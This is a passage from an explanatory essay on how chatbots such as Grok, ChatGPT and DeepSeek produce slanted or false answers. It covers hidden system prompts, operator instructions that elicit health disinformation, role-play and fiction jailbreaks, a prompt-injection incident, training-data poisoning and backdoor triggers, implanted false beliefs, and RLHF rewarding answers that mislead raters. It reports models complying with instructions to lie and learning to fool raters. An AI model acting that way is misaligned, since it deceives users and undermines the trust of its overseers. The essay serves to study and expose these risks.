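One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". That doesn't strictly contradict the studies that found right-wing violence more deadly, because an incident may kill nobody. But an answer that mentions only the number of incidents is at least slanted if right-wing violence killed more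 people.

How to interpret the results depends on whether the reporters used the same model throughout, and The Decoder's account doesn't name the version. If they ran every prompt on one model, the differences must come from the prompts, apart from random variation, but the test would miss any changes to the model that users saw at the time. If they ran each prompt on the model in use when that prompt was active, the arrival of Grok 4 could explain part of the shift. The first possibility fits better with The Decoder's description, which says the reporters recreated older behaviour by applying old prompts.

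The Times also compared the public version of Grok with the one xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these editorial instructions. The business version's answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused a large part of the public version's slant.

The Times took the leftward movement as a sign that Musk's control had limits. One possible reason is that "politically incorrect" describes an attitude without specifying a position on abortion, so the model's position comes from its training. Telling it to think independently may then bring out views that xAI didn't want. An instruction that spelled out the desired answer would make this much less likely.

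A chatbot can also still lean left after a shift to the right. Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of all the models in a study of those released by late summer 2025, according to a co-author's account in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. The Washington Post also found that Grok leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

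### Grok and GPT choose candidates

Musk and X went on to promote Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot, Fox News reports. But people other than its owner can also give Grok instructions. In August 2026, it falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok attributed this to prompt injection, in which an outsider puts an instruction into text the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from someone with authority. Grok's explanation is weak evidence of what happened, but such attacks would let strangers steer a chatbot against its owner's wishes.

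In a much larger test before the American elections of 3 November 2026, the group Convovo and Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh asked two models to choose a candidate in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governorships. They used the APIs, allowed web searches and required a single name. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent. The models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. Antipov's *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (2026) notes that the 92 and 97 percent figures count only answers that named a Republican or a Democrat.

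Grok searched more often for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often for their positions on health care and abortion. Grok cited X in 41 percent of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and sometimes looked up the Democrat while neglecting the Republican.

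The researchers then took 30 races, gave the models the candidates' names and turned off web access:

| | Named the Democrat | Named the Republican | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 0 | 27 |

Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is largely built into the model, whereas Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. Thirty races are too few to establish the causes, as Antipov points out, and a model that declines to answer may still have a preference. But the results suggest that whoever controls how Grok searches could change its recommendations without retraining it.

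Convovo found that each request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the team could neither see nor remove. Parikh thinks these may be hidden instructions, but their origin and effect are unknown. By the usual rule of thumb, they amount to about 900 words, which is enough for political guidance, but they could equally be something routine, such as directions for using the search tool. If xAI was already adding such text in 2025, the supposedly unprompted Grok in the Times test was not entirely unprompted.

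OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT, and that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to recommend anyone at first, but Parikh got similar recommendations from them with simple prompts. McQue also reports that chatbots were recommending candidates to voters. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) tracked four chatbots on six Senate races for two months and found that Grok leaned Republican. These findings show a slant, though its cause in Grok's case remains uncertain. They don't measure disinformation directly, because a recommendation to vote for someone is an opinion.

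### When an operator asks for falsehoods

Most of xAI's known instructions set an attitude for its chatbot or restricted the sources it could use. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an operator explicitly asks for false answers, in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*. They gave five models the same system-level instructions to answer health questions incorrectly but convincingly, then asked each model ten questions, each of them twice.

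Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20. The false answers included claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Ashley Hopkins, the senior author, said in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) that "malicious actors will inevitably attempt to exploit" a technology open to misuse.

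The sample was small, with ten questions each asked twice, but four models gave false answers every time, which leaves little doubt that they would follow such instructions. Claude received the same instructions and gave far fewer false answers. An operator's power over what a chatbot says therefore depends partly on what the developer has done to make the model resist.

The team also showed that someone could build a similar disinformation chatbot in the GPT Store, where people can publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They then searched the store for public chatbots that already seemed to give false health answers. *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation* reports a 97 percent rate of disinformation from these public chatbots. Because the team was looking for bad examples, that can't be taken as the rate for the whole store.

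Developers have since replaced all five models. The closest follow-up, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in November 2025, but with requests from users rather than instructions from operators. The researchers submitted 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six consumer chatbots. A third of the requests were direct, a third asked the chatbot to play a character, and a third presented the task as fiction.

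| Chatbot and model | Direct (of 30) | Character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Despite ChatGPT's perfect record, its model might still comply with an operator, whose instructions rank above a user's. Microsoft's Copilot produced disinformation 60 times out of 90, even though it ran on GPT-5, a close relative of ChatGPT's model. The difference between the models may explain some of the gap, but the companies' own instructions and filters probably matter too. Safeguards can also get worse over time, since Copilot refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023.

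### Slant that nobody asked for

An operator can also slant answers by accident, for example when a publisher tells its chatbot that its readers are conservative, hoping to make the answers more relevant. Neumann and colleagues tested how such information affects six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader". In one condition the description of the user was in the system prompt, and in another the user gave it in the first message. The model then wrote about 200 words on each of the 50 groups.

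A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across all audiences from the highest. If the scores for descriptions of centrists ranged from 0.1 for a centrist audience to 0.8 for a socialist one, the bias would be 0.7. The researchers averaged the bias over the 50 groups and compared the two conditions.

The average was higher with the system prompt for five of the six models. The gap was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4o and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. Each company's larger model showed a bigger gap than its smaller one, so these larger models were not better protected.

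When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the users identified themselves in their own messages, the model gave both a bland description of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

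This comparison is flawed, though, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, while the user's message did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from that extra instruction rather than from where the information was placed. The practical lesson for operators is much the same, since a request to suit the audience is natural in a system prompt.

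In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as allocating organs for transplant. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with those the models produced when given no information about the user. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two adjacent cases leaves five pairs in agreement and one in disagreement, and tau falls to (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

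In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third transplant candidates depending on whether the system prompt or the user's message identified the user as Black, though the user's race should have had no bearing on who needed the organ most. When the system prompt did so, the model also answered in a caricature of Black American speech. Across the scenarios, the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than the user's message did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

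### Does steering give itself away?

Grok's record partly supports the sceptics who expect users to notice steering. Users spotted the February instruction because xAI had left the prompt visible, and the May instruction because Grok kept changing the subject. The July posts were too offensive to miss, and Grok 4's searches appeared in a log that users could read. But a more careful company could avoid all of these giveaways by keeping the prompt and the log private, limiting the instruction to questions about one subject, and asking for a moderate tone.

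The health experiment suggests that such an instruction could work. Modi and colleagues' chatbots answered users' questions in a scientific tone, so users would have needed medical knowledge to notice anything wrong. Platformer expects companies' interventions to become subtler and more relevant to the conversation.

Subtle steering also has problems. The Times test suggests that a vague instruction can push some answers in the wrong direction. A precise instruction is more likely to work, but an employee could leak it or a user could extract it, and the company would find it hard to explain away. The company also has to make sure the instruction still works whenever it updates the model.

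Companies don't always stop steering a chatbot when its hidden instructions become public. xAI removed the February and May instructions after users complained, but it restored the instruction permitting politically incorrect answers within about a week of removing it. Some of Grok's users presumably want such answers, and xAI advertises Grok as less "woke" than other chatbots, so it has little reason to be embarrassed when people notice the instruction.

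Detecting the effect of hidden instructions also requires comparing a chatbot's answers under different instructions. The Times could measure the effect of xAI's instructions because its reporters had the old prompts and could run them again. Convovo's researchers found that Grok favoured Republicans, but they couldn't tell how much the 1,240 unseen tokens contributed because they couldn't remove them and repeat the questions.

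## How training data can put a slant or a falsehood into a model

A slant that a model picks up from its training text is part of the model, so nobody can simply delete it as they could a hidden instruction. Each time the model predicts a passage in pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it slightly better at predicting that passage. One web page therefore changes very little, but a thousand pages that make the same claim push the numbers in roughly the same direction, and pages that contradict the claim push them back.

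Developers usually delete duplicate documents, which limits the effect of simple copying. But this doesn't remove a sentence from Arland's defence ministry that appears in thousands of otherwise different articles.

The language of a question also affects the answer. In training, words in Arland's language mostly appeared alongside other words in that language, so a question in that language draws most on what people published in Arland, while the same question in English draws most on English text. Models carry knowledge from one language to another, so the separation is far from complete. Still, a government that controls nearly everything published in its own language can influence answers in that language much more than its small share of the training text would suggest.

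### Chinese state media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies that tested this idea, five of them about China. The team collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

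In the first study, researchers searched for text from the state's articles in CulturaX, an open collection of training documents taken from the web. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long sequences of words with those articles, or 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese-language part. The share was higher among documents that named Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from about 3 to 24 percent depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would remove little of the text.

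The matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio is a little inflated because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the team searched for text that overlapped with Wikipedia articles, the state's articles still had 12 times as many matches.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so in the second study the team looked for traces of it. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of the state's articles, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether each model produced something very close to the rest. The models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. A model is unlikely to do this unless it has seen the phrases in training. The percentages can't be used to estimate how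 much of the training text came from the state, because the team chose the most distinctive phrases.

In the third study, the team further trained three versions of Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese. The first version got scripted Chinese news, the second got unscripted but state-controlled Chinese news on similar topics from the same years, and the third got a random sample of other Chinese web pages. The team then gave all three the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

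After 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer won almost 80 percent of the time, compared with about half if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said yes, and it still did after 64,000 general web pages. After the same number of scripted articles, it replied that China was a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

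The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part, because it shows that the scripts had an effect beyond the generally friendly tone of Chinese news. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, because Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that could offset the scripts, and because the scripts came last in its training, when text tends to have the most influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their models. The 80 percent figure also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

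The slant spread to other languages, most strongly to those written with similar characters. It was large in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. This pattern is consistent with a model drawing most on training text that shares tokens with the question.

### Asking the same question in two languages

If commercial models had learnt from the same text, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers to hide which language each came from, then asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, no different from guessing.

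The team then used language models as judges to compare more systems. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable in 72.6 percent of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models grow. With some models, asking in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea.

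Researchers' questions might bring out a slant more than ordinary users' questions do, so the fifth study used 822 prompts that real people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The pattern was the same. Half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample asked for help writing a school essay or a work document, so some of the slanted text may have reached other readers.

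People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China than people who write in English do, which could explain these results without any state influence. The sixth study bears on this because it covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The researchers gave four models 4,941 prompts about these countries, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. Where the press was less free, the models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Where it was freest, there was little difference, and some models were slightly less favorable in the local language. People in countries with a free press presumably like their countries too, so patriotism alone doesn't explain the pattern.

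This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways. But the trend did not appear when the team asked the models about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models weren't just more polite in some languages. Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but that state control of the media is the explanation that best fits them all. That seems right to me only in the sense that no rival explanation covers both the Llama experiment and the 37 countries.

 

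The models in these tests are old. The team collected GPT-3.5's answers for the human judges in November 2023, most of the other Chinese-English comparisons date from 2024, and the 37-country study dates from early 2025. On their companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat the second, fourth and sixth studies on models that were current when the article appeared, but the article's own figures all come from the older ones. They also warn that a company could hide the difference between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Users would then get the same answer in every language, but state media could still have influenced it.

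The studies of answers measure how favourable the answers are, but not whether they are true. An answer about Arland's government can become more favourable by adding a true achievement, leaving out a massacre or inventing an election. Only the invented election is false, but the judges would count all three alike. The less favourable answer might even be the less accurate one. So the six studies are good evidence that state media slants what models say, but much weaker evidence that it makes them say false things.

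### How little planted text is enough?

The Chinese government has published its version of events for decades. Someone with a few weeks and a small budget could put a slant or a falsehood into a model only if much less text were enough.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of a popular training dataset with false medical claims and trained models on the result. Replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the text, or one token in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a hospital system whose researchers took part. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the corrupted models could still do well on common medical tests, which made the damage hard to spot.

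In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of 72 models. The documents were meant to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase. The models varied in size, and some were trained on over 20 times as much text as others. Planting 100 documents failed, but 250 were enough for models of every size.

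These results describe the threat differently because one is a percentage of the training data and the other is a fixed number of documents. The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with 0.001 percent of three training collections: those for Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, and the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for its largest model.

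| Training text | 250 documents as a share of it | Documents that make up 0.001 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035 percent | about 70 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016 percent | about 1,550 |
| 15.1 trillion tokens | 0.000003 percent | about 90,000 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, collecting more text makes the attack harder, and poisoning the largest models takes a campaign on the scale of a news agency. If 250 documents are always enough, one person could write them, and collecting more text gives no protection. But nobody has tested whether a fixed number is enough for a model trained on anything close to 15.1 trillion tokens.

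It also may not apply to false beliefs. Nothing else in the training text shows what should follow a meaningless trigger phrase, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. But other pages would contradict a claim that Belmark started the war, and the number of those pages grows with the collection. Souly and colleagues make no claim about beliefs and leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

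An experiment suggests that the number of planted documents matters for preferences too, not only their percentage of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. When the planted text made up 0.001 percent of the total, it raised the smallest model's preference for the favoured company by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as much planted text. The difference could also arise because larger models learn such preferences more quickly.

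An attacker who wanted quick results would probably ignore training and plant pages for chatbots to look up, as Germain did with his hot-dog contest. According to the medical review, hostile instructions in documents that a system reads while answering are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### How firmly a planted falsehood holds

Researchers often say that a model "believes" a claim, meaning that it answers and reasons as though the claim were true, whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such beliefs go. They fine-tuned a large open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true. They did this separately for 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to nonsense about physics.

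Researchers trained models on false claims, one of which was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained model repeated this claim when asked, and used it when writing software for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance. The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the false beliefs survived, and some models tried to persuade the opposing model that the claim was true. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

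Training was less effective at implanting claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used the false law in physics problems, but recognised it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is only partly reassuring about disinformation, because propaganda about a recent war is usually plausible and few older texts may contradict it.

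The false beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues controlled the last stage of training and made the invented documents half of the text in it. The figure therefore doesn't apply to a stranger planting documents on the web, where they would be scattered among billions of others. It is a better guide to what a developer, or anyone who fine-tunes an open model, could do.

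Attributing the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference to whether the models adopted them. This supports the worry that chatbots repeat propaganda in a way that hides where it came from, since these models did not learn to discount a claim because of its source.

False claims learnt in training also withstand challenge better than false claims supplied in a prompt. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in a system prompt, the model often used them but abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models specially trained to accept whatever facts their prompt supplied. They did better than ordinary models with the same prompt, but still gave way under repeated challenge more easily than models that had learnt the facts in training. A user who argues with a chatbot is therefore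 more likely to expose a falsehood that comes from its system prompt than one that comes from its training.

*Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that false facts don't always carry over into decisions. The researchers trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers then had a simple program look for the capital among eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four given cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models given the same training on true statements.

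This seems to conflict with the cake experiment, where the falsehood did affect other tasks. The kind of training may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements that contradict something every model knows, while Slocum and colleagues used varied documents and found that the variety made a claim spread into the model's other reasoning. So a falsehood that people retell in many settings is probably more dangerous than one they repeat as a slogan.

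Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed more than half of them.

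The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Training on passages with the correct number, 24, but the words "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58.3 percent of answers, while passages with the wrong number and the correct legal description never led to it. The experiment was small, with three training runs for each version and one set of claims, but it suggests that a model can learn a misleading story from text whose figures are all correct. Such text would be harder for developers to find by checking facts.

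A slant can also spread well beyond its subject. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained models on documents that described most users of AI as people out to exploit others. The models then judged people in general as less trustworthy and attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests. Their beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1 percent of the training text.

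### What filtering and later training remove

Developers discard most of the web before they train on it. Graf and colleagues simulated what would happen to text that strangers add to other people's web pages. After text extraction, only 5.5 percent of the affected pages passed the filters that Olmo 3's developers used, but pages with ordinary comments did little better, at 7.2 percent. The filters are designed to reject pages that are badly written, repetitive or in the wrong language, not to detect lies.

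Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the same simulation, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting may therefore defend fairly well against the kind of trigger that Souly and colleagues planted, but poorly against ordinary propaganda.

Checking a model's answers works better where experts agree on the facts. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that Alber and colleagues proposed a check for medical answers that could catch around 90% of the harmful content. There is no reference work like those in medicine for who started a war, and the warring parties would dispute any that appeared.

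Post-training can weaken what a model learnt earlier, even if the post-training data never mentions the subject. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, planted text making up 0.1 percent of the training data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary post-training. The smallest model kept more, 7.4 of 18.6 points. If this loss keeps growing with model size, the largest models should lose most of a planted preference, but even the largest model tested was far smaller than commercial models.

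In their state media study, Waight and colleagues found that Llama 2 still had a strong slant after post-training. The post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese, which may be why it did so little to reduce the slant. Developers who do most of their post-training in English may be leaving slants in other languages untouched.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger. They did not test whether triggers survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier research on this as inconclusive. For false facts, more training on other subjects may not help at all. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training models on text that left out the affected countries, the models gave the false capitals slightly more often than before.

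After training on the correct facts, models that had read false capitals in place of the true ones again preferred the true ones on direct questions 96.4 to 100 percent of the time. But in the card game they found the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, no better than chance, while models with the same corrective training and no false facts found it 88.4 percent of the time. The harm was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they normally would on the web. A developer who corrects a falsehood therefore needs to test more than the original question.

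### Text that the developer chooses

Outsiders who want to slant a model have to get their text into the training data the developer selects. A developer who wants a slant, or is required to produce one, can choose the documents, decide how often the model sees each one, and reinforce the slant in post-training. Chinese developers are the best-studied example because Chinese law requires them to restrict political content.

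Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the prompts. GPT-4o's Chinese answers already leaned towards the Chinese government, so the general state of the Chinese web can't easily explain the gap. Something the company DeepSeek did must have added to it, but the comparison can't separate the effect of its choice of training documents from that of its post-training.

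US government tests come closer to measuring misinformation. In autumn 2025, NIST, the federal standards agency, reported that tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. The comparison covered three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). It used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site.

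A model can repeat misleading claims four times as often as another and still repeat them rarely. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. Most answers therefore did not repeat such claims, even though the questions were chosen for their political sensitivity. A model can also serve a censor by refusing to answer or changing the subject, which a count of false narratives would miss. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, and its choice of questions and of what counts as misleading deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

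CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, alongside models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in four languages. NIST reports that Kimi aligned with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, about the same as a DeepSeek model. For the newer DeepSeek V4, NIST lists results in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not in alignment with state narratives. The published scores on those narratives may therefore not describe the Chinese models that people use now.

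Developers control the text their models are trained on, and Elon Musk has proposed using that control to rewrite the text itself. In June 2025, the same month he accused Grok of parroting the media, Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain the model on the result. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. It opened with roughly 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia. Readers could suggest corrections but could not edit the articles.

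Training on machine-written text is common; the K2 Team, for example, generated 10 trillion tokens. A rewrite that really deleted errors would improve a model, but xAI's plan is worrying because one company would decide what counts as an error. xAI could also avoid the main obstacle a propagandist faces by deleting documents that contradict its version, in addition to adding documents that support it. Slocum and colleagues' false claims failed when they clashed with what the model already knew, but a model trained only on xAI's version would have no conflicting knowledge.

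A rewritten corpus might also succeed where xAI's system prompts failed. Those prompts moved some of Grok's answers to the left, possibly because of views the model had learnt in training, and new training text would change those views directly. But the new text would contain Grok's own mistakes as well as its corrections.

Grokipedia could influence other companies' models too, because their crawlers can collect it. It would probably make up a small share of their training data, since Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's training collection, according to Graf and colleagues, and Grokipedia started with far fewer articles. As with Chinese state media, its influence would depend mostly on how many other sites repeated its wording. Anyone can search Olmo 3's training data for such repetition, but xAI doesn't publish Grok's, so outsiders can't tell how much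 of the rewriting has taken place.

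## How reward signals can produce falsehoods nobody asked for

A company that rewrites its training text at least knows that it is changing what the model will say. The effects of rewards are harder to predict, because developers can reward only what they can measure, and they can measure approval much more easily than truth.

### From ratings to a changed model

Post-training on people's judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose a user asks how many people died when Belmark shelled Arland's border towns, and the model writes two answers. In one, it confidently gives a precise but false figure. In the other, it accurately states that the reports conflict. A rater reads both and picks the one they think is better.

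After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the usual version, a gap of 0.5 predicts that they will prefer it about 62 percent of the time. The developer then uses these scores as the reward signal in post-training, so nobody needs to read the answers at this stage.

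The developer wants correct answers but trains on a machine's prediction of ratings from people who may be in a hurry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that this prediction reproduces the raters' weaknesses. Raters overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

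If the developer maximised the reward and nothing else, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. The strength of this penalty is a number called β (beta). A standard result gives the best the model can do under this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

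The symbol ∝ means we work out the right-hand side for every possible answer, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. A large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour, and a small β lets the reward dominate.

Say the old model gave the false death toll 20 percent of the time and the accurate one 80 percent. The false answer scores 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. The false answer's weight is then 0.20 × exp(0.5 / 0.25), or 0.20 × 7.39, which is about 1.48. The accurate answer keeps its weight of 0.80. The false answer's share is 1.48 / 2.28, so its probability rises from 20 percent to about 65 percent. With β at 0.125, it would rise to 93 percent.

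The raters in this example only mildly preferred the false answer and would have picked the accurate one more than a third of the time. Training still produced a model that usually gives the false answer. Real training only approximates the formula, and a real model has far more than two possible answers, but the example shows why a small flaw in the ratings can matter a lot.

### Why guessing pays

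Developers also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to make things up.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 percent chance of guessing correctly averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", and even a 1 percent chance makes guessing the higher-scoring choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

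A penalty for errors reverses this. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model scores higher by saying that it doesn't know. More generally, if we want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t, we should set the penalty at t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state them in the instructions.

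Their paper opens with a question about Kalai's own birthday. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some of these errors come from pretraining rather than rewards. Kalai and colleagues show that some would occur even if the training text contained no errors. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training affects whether the model admits that it doesn't know. Web search helps, but the incentive to guess remains whenever a search finds nothing conclusive.

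The arithmetic is correct, but it's less clear how much of the problem it explains. A benchmark score affects a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between versions, because it is not itself a reward signal. The argument also applies mostly to plain errors that favour nobody, such as a wrong birthday. Benchmarks have no agreed answer to questions like who started a disputed war, so raters' preferences probably matter more there.

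### Do models learn to fool their raters?

The best-known experiment on this question has not held up well. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the model's answers, with three minutes for each.

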